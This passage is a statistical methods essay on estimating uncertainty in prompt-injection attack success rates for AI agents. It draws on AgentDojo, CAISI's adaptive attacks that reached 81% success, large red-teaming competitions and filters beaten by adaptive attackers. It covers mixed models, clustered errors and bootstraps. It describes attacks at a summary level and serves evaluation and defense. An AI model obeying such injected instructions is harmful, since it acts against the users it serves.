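Treating the cases as fixed is often correct. Ye recommends it for reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection of items. Repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between problems are not sampling noise. In the extreme case, a model always succeeds on half of the problems and never succeeds on the other half. Its score is then 50% every time and has no sampling error, but the naive formula gives the largest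 standard error possible for that number of problems.

In regression testing, for example, engineers rerun the same cases after each update to check whether something that used to work has broken. With ten runs of each of the 240 cases before and after an update, and the same assumed shares, the interval for the change in the score would be ±1.5 points. The engineers can therefore detect a small decline on these cases without knowing how the agent would respond to others.

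A complete list of forbidden actions is also a fixed population, and its owner may care more about each action than about the average. In an example from the *Technical Blog* of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the average success rate across five injection tasks was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. The average gives sending an innocuous email the same weight as running a malicious script, which had a high success rate and could open the way to many other attacks. Even a complete list covers only the attacker's goals. An attacker can word the injection for each goal in countless ways, so the templates are still a sample.

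Other cases come from no defined population. An evaluator may have collected past incidents, or attacks that colleagues found interesting. Nelder's rule is that inference from a non-random selection applies only to the selected items. An interval for "similar attacks" would then have a precise width even though "similar" is undefined, so the fixed-case interval is more accurate to report.

The conclusion must be equally narrow, though. A commenter on Jessica's post describes psychologists who generalized broadly from small experiments and then, when those failed to replicate, emphasized how narrow the original conditions had been. Benchmark papers would invite the same criticism if they called an agent secure based on an interval for 240 particular cases.

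### Attackers search for attacks that work

All four claims concern averages, but attackers look for an attack that works instead of picking one at random. A defender may therefore care about the most effective attack available rather than a typical one, and even the widest interval in the table does not estimate how well that attack works.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that the evaluator must define through a threat model. The definition covers what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue, what resources they have, and how the outcomes of several attempts combine into one result. The last choice alone can change the rate greatly. One study they re-examined allowed 392 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with that many attempts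 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI found a smaller effect in its five injection tasks, where the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

CAISI also tested attacks adapted to the model, using an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's workspace user tasks, then tested them on held-out user tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three suites, although the team had developed them only for the workspace suite.

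Because the tasks were held out, this is good evidence for the second claim in the table, that these attacks also work with new user tasks. But no calculation from the old attacks could have predicted the 81%. Even if the 11% had come from only six independent observations, a Wilson interval would have reached no higher than 51%. An interval from the old attacks describes only the population of attacks produced in the same way. The new attacks came from a search for one particular model's weaknesses, so they belong to a different population.

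The old results also contained little information about other wordings. AgentDojo's standard run uses a single template, so it can't show how much the success rate varies between templates. Testing more templates would help, but a random sample can still miss a rare wording that works well. Suppose that 99% of possible wordings succeed 5% of the time and the remaining 1% succeed 80% of the time. The average success rate is 5.8%. An evaluator who tests six random wordings has a 94% chance of missing the effective kind, while an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding it. The evaluator may therefore estimate the average accurately without learning that the effective wordings exist.

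Published attacks may also be weaker than new ones because developers have prepared for them. CAISI notes that the upgraded Claude model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that one defensive filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but 28% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could revise them after seeing which worked.

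A worst-case rate is hard to estimate from any finite test. Ye shows this for the share of problems that a model can ever solve. Each problem it has solved counts toward a lower bound, but a problem it has never solved may still have a small probability of success, so the upper bound stays close to 100%. Similarly, an agent may be vulnerable even if a search finds no successful attack, but one successful attack proves that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as a source of such "existence proofs", which don't need a success rate.

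### Why averages still matter

Large competitions suggest that most agents fail in the worst case. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) reports on 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents. Only about 3% succeeded, but nearly all the agents violated most of the tested policies within 10 to 100 queries. In a later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants successfully attacked all 13 models, which dated from 2025.

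If every model eventually fails, users can compare models by their average attack success rate but not by their worst case. In the later competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference would matter to an attacker who has to pay for each attempt or who risks discovery. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise concludes that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of the models they might adopt.

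The comparison still depends on the population of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, but skipped some for models without image support. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most vulnerable by a wide margin, now had a rate of 45%, below the 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. A fair comparison also requires attackers to put equal effort into both models. A rate of 81% for attacks tuned to one model and 11% for untuned attacks on another would not show that the second model is safer.

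### Items from a few authors

A 95% interval for new tasks and new attacks applies to items produced by the same process as the original ones. If that process generated many suites and an evaluator calculated a valid interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average success rate for the process. The process includes the authors' habits and their ideas of a plausible attack, so the interval does not apply to tasks and attacks that other authors would write.

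In the variance formula, authors are one more factor, with injection tasks nested within them. Suppose that one third of the 30% share for injection tasks comes from differences between authors and the rest from differences between tasks by the same author. If one person writes all six injection tasks, the term for injection tasks becomes

$$\frac{0.10}{1}+\frac{0.20}{6}=0.133$$

instead of 0.050. The correct interval for attacks by new authors is then ±36.4 points. But all six tasks share the author's effect, so the data contain no trace of how much authors differ. An evaluator who estimates the variance from those six tasks would calculate about ±19.2 points.

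In Qiu's SWE-bench results, intervals calculated by resampling whole repositories never contained the score on all 500 tasks when the 40 tasks used all came from one repository. With two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. Qiu obtained 94% to 95% coverage by widening the ordinary interval with a correlation estimated from ten other systems' results on the same benchmark. An evaluator could similarly estimate differences between attack authors by testing agents on attacks from several teams.

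A public competition brings in many more attack authors, but their contributions can be very unequal. Dziemian and colleagues had 464 participants and identified five families of attacks that worked across models and scenarios with only small changes, four of which each came from a single participant. For scenarios with tool-using agents, the published 95% interval runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, the width expected from about 90,000 independent attempts. But the attempts covered at most 18 scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

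## Estimating variance with crossed random-effects models

So far, all the intervals for new tasks and new attacks have depended on assumed variance shares. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the variance components from the same results as the score. For a complete grid, this takes only averages and squares. A small table shows how the method works and how little an evaluator can learn from a few injection tasks.

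### A worked example with twelve cells

Suppose an evaluator crosses four user tasks with three injection tasks and runs each pair ten times. Each cell in this invented table gives the share of that pair's ten runs in which the attack succeeded.

| User task | Injection task A | Injection task B | Injection task C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
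| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The score is 0.5, from 60 successes in 120 runs. An analysis of variance starts with a mean square for each source of variation, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. Each user-task mean covers three cells, so its squared deviation from 0.5 counts three times. Each injection-task mean covers four:

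$$MS_A = \frac{3\,(0^2+0^2+0.1^2+0.1^2)}{4-1} = 0.02, \qquad MS_B = \frac{4\,(0.4^2+0^2+0.4^2)}{3-1} = 0.64$$

The third mean square measures what the row and column means leave unexplained. For user task 4 and injection task A, the means predict 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.8. The cell contains 0.9, so the remainder is 0.1. Four cells have a remainder of ±0.1, and the other eight have none:

$$MS_R = \frac{4\times 0.1^2}{(4-1)(3-1)} = 0.0067$$

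This last mean square estimates the interaction plus the run noise that survives averaging over $K=10$ runs, $\sigma^2_{AB}+\sigma^2_e/K$. The same variation also makes the row and column means differ a little by chance, so the evaluator subtracts it before estimating the other components:

$$\hat\sigma^2_A = \frac{0.02-0.0067}{3} = 0.0044, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_B = \frac{0.64-0.0067}{4} = 0.158$$

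Putting these estimates into the variance formula for a crossed average gives

$$\frac{0.0044}{4}+\frac{0.158}{3}+\frac{0.0067}{12} = 0.0544$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.0544, which is 0.233. Treating the 120 runs as independent gives 0.046. The effective sample size is 0.25/0.0544, or about 4.6, and injection tasks account for 97% of the score's variance. The evaluator could have gotten nearly the same standard error from the three injection-task means alone. Their standard deviation is 0.4, and $0.4/\sqrt{3}$ is 0.231.

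Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives an interval from 4% to 96%. Even this is too narrow, because the evaluator has estimated the spread of attacks from only three of them. Satterthwaite's approximation calculates how many degrees of freedom the estimated variance has:

$$\frac{(MS_A+MS_B-MS_R)^2}{\dfrac{MS_A^2}{3}+\dfrac{MS_B^2}{2}+\dfrac{MS_R^2}{6}} \approx 2.1$$

With 2.1 degrees of freedom, the t multiplier is about 4.1 instead of 1.96. The interval becomes ±97 points, which extends past both ends of the 0% to 100% scale. Switching to log-odds keeps the limits within the scale but doesn't make the result more informative. A t interval for the average log-odds of the three injection tasks runs from 0.4% to 99.6% when converted back to a rate.

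So the 120 runs provide almost no information about new attacks, but they give a fairly precise estimate for these twelve pairs. The variance between runs of the same pair averages 0.15, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15/120}=0.035$ and an interval of about ±7 points.

The repeated runs also allow a separate estimate of the interaction. Run noise alone should contribute 0.15/10 = 0.015 to the third mean square, but that mean square is only 0.0067. Subtracting gives an interaction variance of −0.0083. A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace the estimate with zero. Negative estimates are common in small tables. If there were no interaction, chance would give a mean square this small about 15% of the time.

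### Restricted maximum likelihood and the logistic mixed model

These calculations need a complete grid. In a benchmark with gaps, such as INFUSE, two user tasks may have different averages only because they were paired with different attacks. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem by finding the parameter values that would make the observed results most probable. But its variance estimates tend to be too small, because it measures deviations from the estimated mean as if that were the true mean. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this, much as dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects an ordinary sample variance. For a complete grid, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, as long as none of them is negative.

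Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe a widely used package for the programming language R that offers both methods. The evaluator states the model as a formula:

```
lmer(success ~ 1 + (1 | user_task) + (1 | injection_task)
               + (1 | user_task:injection_task))
```

*Symbolic Formulae for Linear Mixed Models* (2019) explains that the right side of each vertical bar names the groups and the left side lists what may differ between them. So the term `(1 | injection_task)` gives each injection task its own shift up or down. The colon in the last term forms one group for each pair. On the invented table, REML would set the pair variance to zero and give a standard error of 0.232, almost the same as the hand calculation.

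The `lmer` function assumes normally distributed effects and noise, which is a poor description of zeros and ones. A logistic mixed model adds the effects on the log-odds scale instead:

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + w_{ij}$$

Here $u_i$ is the effect of the user task, $v_j$ the effect of the injection task (the attack), and $w_{ij}$ the effect of the pair. Each kind of effect has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation. Suppose $\mu=0$, which corresponds to a 50% success rate. An injection task with an effect of +2 raises the rate to 88%, a user task with an effect of −1 lowers it to 73%, and a pair effect of −1 brings it back to 50%. In lme4, the function for this model is `glmer`:

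```
glmer(success ~ 1 + (1 | user_task) + (1 | injection_task)
                + (1 | user_task:injection_task), family = binomial)
```

Fitting this model is harder because the software has to average the likelihood over all possible values of the unobserved effects. In a crossed grid, every user task is linked to every injection task, so the calculation doesn't break down into one small problem per task, and the software has to approximate it. In one check, Hardy and colleagues used the Laplace method, which replaces the function to be averaged with a normal curve around its peak.

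An agent suite needs at least two kinds of random effect, for user tasks and injection tasks, whereas Keller and colleagues needed only one, for questions.

### Why one run per pair is not enough to find the interaction

With a single run of each task-attack pair, the third mean square estimates $\sigma^2_{AB}+\sigma^2_e$, and no calculation can separate the two terms. An unexpected success may come from a pair that always succeeds or from one that succeeds half the time.

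One run per pair isn't enough to estimate the pair effects, even in a logistic model, where the noise in a run with success probability $p$ has to be $p(1-p)$. The probability of a single success depends only on the average over all possible pair effects. Larger pair effects pull that average toward 50%, and larger values of the other parameters push it back. For example, a model without pair effects and with a standard deviation of 1.3 between injection tasks predicts practically the same results as one where pair effects and injection tasks both have a standard deviation of 2, if $\mu$ and the user-task effects grow in the same proportion as the injection-task effects.

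Hardy and colleagues faced the same problem with agent leaderboards, where repeated runs of the same task, model and scaffold were rare. They fixed the residual variance at $\pi^2/3$ and treated the three-way interaction as part of it. As a check, they added a random effect for each observation, and their reliability estimates barely changed. *AI Cartography* (2026) also leaves the highest-order interaction in the residual when it splits the variance of leaderboard scores among features such as a model's architecture and the contributor who submitted it.

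The ambiguity matters for claims about the existing pairs and for deciding whether more runs would help. It doesn't affect claims about new user tasks and new attacks, because the variance formula for those claims uses only the sum.

### From log-odds to an attack success rate

A fitted logistic model gives $\mu$ and several standard deviations, but readers want an attack success rate. Converting $\mu$ directly to a probability gives the success rate for a task-attack pair whose effects are all zero, which can be far from the average rate. Suppose $\mu=-3$ and the combined standard deviation of the effects is 2.5. That pair has a success rate of 4.7%, while the average over all pairs, calculated numerically, is 16%. Attacks rarely succeed in most pairs, but they succeed often in a minority, which raises the average. An evaluator who reported 4.7% would understate the average attack success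 rate by more than a factor of three.

A simulation gives both the average and its interval:

1. Take one plausible set of values for $\mu$ and the standard deviations.
2. Draw effects for many new user tasks, injection tasks and pairs, and add them to $\mu$.
3. Convert each sum to a probability and average the probabilities.
4. Repeat with thousands of other plausible sets. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

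A Bayesian fit gives plausible sets of parameter values directly. With `glmer`, the evaluator can get them by simulating new results from the fitted model and refitting it to each simulated dataset.

The evaluator chooses which effects to draw based on the claim. For a claim about new user tasks with the existing attacks, the evaluator keeps each attack's estimated $v_j$ in every set and draws only user-task and pair effects. For a claim about the existing test cases, the evaluator averages their fitted probabilities. The evaluator also uses the simulated probabilities to calculate the variance components on the probability scale, which the effective sample size formula uses. To calculate the component for injection tasks, the evaluator averages each simulated injection task's success probability over many user tasks and takes the variance of these averages.

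### HiBayES and the influence of priors

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before we see the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, from which software draws thousands of samples. Each sample contains a value for every parameter, so the results include uncertainty about the standard deviations.

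*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such analyses. Its models share information between groups, so the estimate for a group with little data moves toward the others. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. An average over all items would be about 78%, because most are reasoning items. The hierarchical model treats the two domains as draws from a population of domains and puts the overall score midway between their scores.

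With only two domains, however, the data provide little information about how much domains differ, so the estimate depends strongly on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. That prior puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, which corresponds to about five percentage points at a success rate near 50%. The two observed scores are 1.8 apart in log-odds. A rough calculation from these scores puts the most probable standard deviation at about 0.35 with the published prior and about 0.9 with a scale of 1. The choice of prior therefore changes the estimated standard deviation by a factor of about 2.6, even with 8,025 answers.

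An evaluator who used the published prior for injection tasks would be assuming that all attacks work about equally well. A prior predictive check, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend, can catch this. The evaluator simulates success rates from the prior alone and checks whether they look realistic. If attacks in earlier evaluations ranged from 0% to 90%, a prior that almost never produces such a range is too narrow.

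Luettgau and colleagues also analyzed GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten runs per task and model. On most tasks, models succeeded in all their runs or none. A beta-binomial model described these results better than a binomial one because it draws a separate success probability for each combination of model, task and test condition, which allows many probabilities close to 0 or 1. The pair effect $w_{ij}$ serves the same purpose in the crossed model. It may also matter for attack benchmarks, since some injections succeed every time with one user task and never with another. With only one run per pair, the beta-binomial doesn't help, because a single yes-or-no outcome follows the same distribution under the binomial and the beta-binomial.

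In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues recommend treating two models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This is risky for small benchmarks, because an interval can be wide just from having few data. With three injection tasks, an agent's interval might run from 1% to 99% and contain almost any other agent's interval, so under this rule, very different agents would count as equivalent.

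### Too few injection tasks

AgentDojo's suites originally had five to nine injection tasks each, and the workspace suite later grew to 14. With so few attacks, any estimate of how much attacks vary is rough, even with unlimited user tasks and runs. The values below are illustrative calculations that assume normally distributed attack effects.

| Injection tasks | 95% interval for their variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Multiplier instead of 1.96 |
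|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 0.39 to 6.0 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 0.42 to 4.8 | 2.45 |
| 9 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 2.31 |
| 14 | 0.53 to 2.6 | 2.16 |

In the earlier illustration of a 40×6 suite, the interval was ±23.0 points if the evaluator knew the variance components. If the evaluator instead estimates them and gets the same values, Satterthwaite's approximation widens the interval to about ±29 points.

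The results of Hardy and colleagues show the same problem in real data. They fitted a Bayesian logistic model to 29,923 agent runs and estimated these standard deviations in log-odds:

| Source of variation | Number of levels | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within a benchmark | 1,117 | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Models | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Scaffolds | 13 | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
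| Benchmarks | 9 | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |

Tasks and benchmarks have almost the same estimated standard deviation, but the interval for benchmarks is more than eight times as wide. The data are compatible with almost no differences between scaffolds and with very large ones. Part of that uncertainty arises because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

Hardy and colleagues used a much wider prior than the one in *HiBayES*, which has a scale of 0.1. Half of the probability in their prior lies above about 1.9. This stabilized the estimates without ruling out large differences. They warn that priors can produce an estimate even where the data provide almost no basis for one.

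Analysts should sometimes leave out an estimate because the data can't support it. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) used a Bayesian crossed model, with interactions such as `(1 | model:language)`, to study why language models do better in some languages than in others. Its two main analyses covered more than 60 languages each. It left a third group of benchmarks, on text generation, out of the main analysis because they covered only 12 languages, too few to separate the effects of script and language family.

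Software can also estimate a variance as exactly zero when the true value is large enough to matter. Suppose that in a 40×6 suite with one run per pair, user tasks contribute no variance and injection tasks account for 2.6% of it, just enough to double the variance of the score. By an approximate calculation, the estimated injection-task variance would be zero or negative in about one suite in five. If the evaluator then dropped the term from the model, they would get the naive interval, with a standard error about 30% too small.

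A fit with a variance at zero, or a correlation at exactly ±1, is called singular. Singularity means that the data can't support all the parameters, and it is not evidence that attacks are equally effective. An evaluator can keep the term and use a weakly informative prior, or take a variance estimate from other agents tested on similar attacks. There is little disagreement about keeping random intercepts. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand foreign accents, included intercepts for listeners, talkers and sentences by default and calls this choice uncontroversial.

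### Random slopes and the dispute over maximal models

Researchers disagree much more about random slopes, which matter when an evaluation compares two conditions, such as an agent with and without a defense. Let $x$ be 0 without the defense and 1 with it. A model with slopes is

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + (\beta + s_i + t_j)\,x$$

The intercepts $u_i$ and $v_j$ let the success rate without the defense vary across tasks and attacks. The slopes $s_i$ and $t_j$ let the effect of the defense vary across them too. Without slopes, the model assumes that the defense changes the log-odds by the same amount $\beta$ for every task and attack. In lme4, `(1 + defense | injection_task)` gives each injection task an intercept and a slope.

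Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argued that researchers who test a hypothesis should include every slope that the design allows, which they called the maximal model. They simulated experiments in which 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items under two conditions, with no true average difference between the conditions. At an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the results were:

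| Analysis | False positives with 12 items | False positives with 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| By-subjects test ($F_1$) | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Maximal model | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| min $F'$ | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The intercept-only model did worse than a test that ignores items, because it treated differences in how people and items responded to the conditions as independent noise in each row. Doubling the number of items made the problem worse. The standard error shrank as rows were added, but the sample still had the same 24 people, who differed in how they responded to the conditions. After Barr and colleagues adjusted for false positives, the intercept-only model also had less power than the maximal model.

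Researchers often left out random slopes. Of 20 articles in the *Journal of Memory and Language* that Barr and colleagues examined, six used only intercepts without giving a reason, six didn't describe their random effects, and three used maximal models. The practice continues in AI research. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tests how modality and search affect language models' answers on safety benchmarks, and its mixed-effects models include only a random intercept for each prompt. The intercept accounts for some prompts being harder than others, but not for search helping with some prompts and hurting with others.

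The main reply came from Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015, published in a journal in 2017). They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions. When the effect was the same for every person and item, the maximal model detected it 36.4% of the time and the intercept-only model 45.5%. The maximal model's false-positive rate was 3.0% instead of the intended 5%, so it lost power by being stricter than intended.

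Matuschek and colleagues propose starting with the maximal model and removing terms that the data don't support. They test terms at a lenient significance level of 0.2, since the usual 0.05 would remove too many real slopes. In their simulations, this procedure had more power than the maximal model when slopes varied little, and its false-positive rate was not much higher than the maximal model's worst rate. They say they are not proposing "a new dogma" and want researchers to publish their data and code so that others can check the choice of model.

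The two groups reached different conclusions partly because they simulated different conditions. Barr and colleagues drew slope variances from the same range as the noise variance, so slopes were often large. In the simulations of Matuschek and colleagues, the slope variance for people or for items never exceeded 16% of the noise variance. Leaving out slopes is dangerous when they vary as much as in the first set of simulations, but often harmless when they vary as little as in the second. Barr and colleagues also simulated the case with no slope variation, but considered the power lost by including slopes minor.

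Agent defenses probably resemble the first setting. AgentDojo's tool restriction, for example, can stop only the attacks that need an extra tool. A slope that varies this much between injection tasks belongs in the model even if six injection tasks are too few to make the variation statistically significant.

Such a model may still fail to fit. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, an experiment on how people process translations, had 24 items for each direction of translation. The maximal models gave singular fits and unstable variances, so the researchers kept only intercepts. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is worse for yes-or-no outcomes, especially when success rates are near 0 or 1, and that removing terms based on the data may be more justifiable there. In their simulations, a model that kept the slopes but assumed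 they were uncorrelated with the intercepts had the same false-positive rates as the maximal model, so dropping correlations is a safer first step than dropping slopes.

Even a correctly specified model can be unreliable with few items. When Matuschek and colleagues reduced their simulation to 30 people and 10 items, the maximal model gave too many false positives over much of the range. With six injection tasks, an evaluator can avoid the model by calculating how much the defense lowers the attack success rate on each injection task and applying a t test to the six differences, with five degrees of freedom. This test allows the defense's effect to vary between injection tasks. It ignores most of the variation between user tasks, but in a suite with 40 user tasks that variation largely averages out.

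## Two-way clustered errors, bootstraps and scores near zero

A mixed-effects model usually assumes that the effects of user tasks and injection tasks follow a normal distribution. An evaluator who doubts that assumption can calculate a standard error from just the outcomes and a record of which rows share a task. The simplest methods group rows by one factor, and extensions group them by two. When no attack succeeds, all of these methods give a standard error of zero, even though the true success rate may be above zero.

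### Clustering on one factor

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for language model benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. Let $s_i$ be the score in row $i$ and $\bar s$ the average of all $n$ rows. Apart from a small adjustment, the squared standard error is

$$V = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2$$

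where $c$ runs over the groups, or clusters. The inner sum adds up the deviations from the average within one cluster. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel. If they tend to have the same sign, the sum is large, and so is the standard error.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the naive one. The questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was only 1.10 on another reading test, RACE-H.

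The formula assumes that clusters are independent of each other, which is reasonable for DROP, where each question belongs to one passage. But MGSM, a third test in Miller's analysis, has a crossed design, with 250 math problems that each appear in ten languages. Clustering by problem gives an interval for new problems in the same ten languages. Software now makes such calculations easy. For example, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes clustered errors for repeated answers to the same question.

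An evaluator might cluster an agent benchmark by user task in the same way. In the invented table of four user tasks and three injection tasks, the three cells for user task 3 are 0.3 above average in total, those for user task 4 are 0.3 below, and the other two user tasks are exactly average. This gives

$$V_{\text{tasks}} = \frac{0.3^2+0.3^2}{12^2} = 0.00125$$

and a standard error of 0.035. That is smaller than the 0.046 from treating all 120 runs as independent, and far below the 0.233 from the mean squares.

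Clustering by user task misses the differences between attacks because every cluster contains the same strong, medium and weak attacks, so their deviations cancel. A stronger set of attacks would have raised all four user-task averages together, without affecting the differences between them. The small standard error is therefore suitable only for a claim about new user tasks with the same three attacks.

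### Clustering on both factors

In 2011, the economists Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller published a formula for data with several overlapping sets of clusters. With two sets, it is

$$V = V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{attacks}} - V_{\text{cells}}$$

Each term is the one-way formula, clustered by user task, by injection task, or by the pair. $V_{\text{tasks}}$ adds up the products of deviations for all rows that share a user task, and $V_{\text{attacks}}$ does the same for rows that share an injection task. Rows from the same pair appear in both sums, so subtracting $V_{\text{cells}}$ removes the duplicate. The formula leaves out the products for rows with no task in common, on the assumption that those rows are uncorrelated.

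In the invented table, the four cells for injection task A are 1.6 above average in total, and those for C are 1.6 below. The squared deviations of the twelve individual cells add up to 1.38. The result is

$$V = \frac{0.18 + 5.12 - 1.38}{144} = 0.0272$$

and the standard error is 0.165. This is much better than 0.035, but still well below 0.233. Part of the shortfall arises because the formula, like maximum likelihood, measures deviations from the sample's own average. The usual correction multiplies each term by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of clusters: four user tasks, three injection tasks and twelve pairs.

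| Clusters | Standard error without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks only | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| Injection tasks only | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| Both | 0.165 | 0.211 |

The corrected two-way result is still too low. Subtracting $V_{\text{cells}}$ is meant to avoid counting the noise in each cell twice, but a cell's deviation also includes the effect of its injection task, so the subtraction removes some real variance too. In a 4×3 grid, the corrected formula recovers on average 82% of the variance due to injection tasks, while the uncorrected formula recovers 50%. In a 40×6 suite, they recover 98% and 81% respectively. The correction therefore matters for AgentDojo's suites and leaves only a small bias.

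In the table, the corrected standard error falls from 0.231 to 0.211 after accounting for user tasks as well as injection tasks. This extra correction should not reduce the uncertainty. When the standard error falls like this, the larger value is safer to report.

The estimated variance can be negative. This happens in the earlier example where attacks succeed only when the languages match, if each language has one user task and one injection task. $V_{\text{tasks}}$ and $V_{\text{attacks}}$ are then zero, so subtracting $V_{\text{cells}}$ leaves −0.0625. An evaluator who gets a negative variance needs another method or more data.

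Even an unbiased standard error is imprecise when it comes from a few clusters. Citing Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, Zhu (2026) warns in *SwarmSafe-Delta* that intervals from few clusters can be fragile. An interval based on six injection tasks therefore needs a t multiplier of about 2.6 instead of 1.96.

### Resampling runs, cases and applications

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the observed one. The simplest version draws rows at random, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. The evaluator calculates the score on each of thousands of these datasets, then uses the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error or the middle 95% of them as a 95% confidence interval.

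On the invented table, a bootstrap that resamples individual runs gives a standard error of 0.046, the same as the naive formula. Each resampled dataset has about 40 runs of each injection task, so the mix of attacks hardly changes. The standard error therefore includes the variation from rerunning the same attacks but leaves out the variation from writing three new ones.

Resampling whole clusters solves this problem when the data have only one set of clusters. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that corrupt a task the agent is already doing, such as inflating a refund. They wrote 1,433 attacks for 90 cases and ran each attack on five models, for 7,165 runs. Without a defense, 17.0% succeeded. Their bootstrap resamples whole cases and gives a 95% interval of 13.3% to 21.1%. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of only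 ±0.9 points. Each attack belongs to only one case, so the design is nested, and clustering by case is enough for a claim about new cases and the same models.

*MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps. Agents that received only the packaged app triggered a vulnerability in 36 of 125 configurations, or 28.8%. The configurations covered only 13 applications, and resampling whole applications gave an interval from 14.4% to 46.2%. A Wilson interval that treated all 125 configurations as independent would run from about 22% to 37%. Without wallabag, openhab and four applications with publicly known vulnerabilities, the rate fell to 11 of 65, or 16.9%.

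### The pigeonhole bootstrap

For a crossed grid, the statistician Peter McCullagh proposed in 2000 to draw rows and columns separately. Owen named this the pigeonhole bootstrap, after Cornfield and Tukey's model of crossed experiments, and extended it to tables with gaps and unequal variances. It works as follows for the invented table:

1. Draw four user tasks with replacement, such as 1, 3, 3 and 4.
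2. Draw three injection tasks with replacement, such as A, A and C.
3. Keep every cell where a drawn user task meets a drawn injection task, repeating it as often as the draws require.
4. Average these cells. In this example, the score is 67.5% instead of the original 50%.
5. Repeat many times.

The mix of attacks now varies. Injection task A is missing from about 30% of the new datasets, and in one dataset out of nine, all three draws are the same attack. If a pair was never tested, its cell stays empty, so the method doesn't require a made-up outcome for it.

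The evaluator doesn't need a model of the effects and can apply the method to statistics other than an average. Owen used it to check whether Netflix customers gave higher ratings on Sundays than on Tuesdays. The averages differed by 0.02 points, but across ten resamples the mean difference was about eight times its standard deviation. That is too large to attribute to the particular movies and customers in the data.

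McCullagh also proved that no bootstrap of this kind can give exactly the right variance for the average of a crossed table. The pigeonhole version tends to overestimate it in large tables because it counts cell noise about three times, in the differences between user-task averages, the differences between injection-task averages, and the variation among individual cells. Owen considers the overestimate mild if each task appears in many rows and noise doesn't dominate. Subtracting twice the variance that an ordinary row bootstrap gives would remove the excess, but the result can be negative.

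The method is less cautious with few injection tasks. With $J$ injection tasks, it captures only $(J-1)/J$ of the variance due to them, which is two thirds for three tasks and five sixths for six. On the invented table, it gives a standard error of 0.193, below the 0.233 from the mean squares. The middle 95% of its scores runs from about 13% to 88%, while the t interval runs from 0% to 100%.

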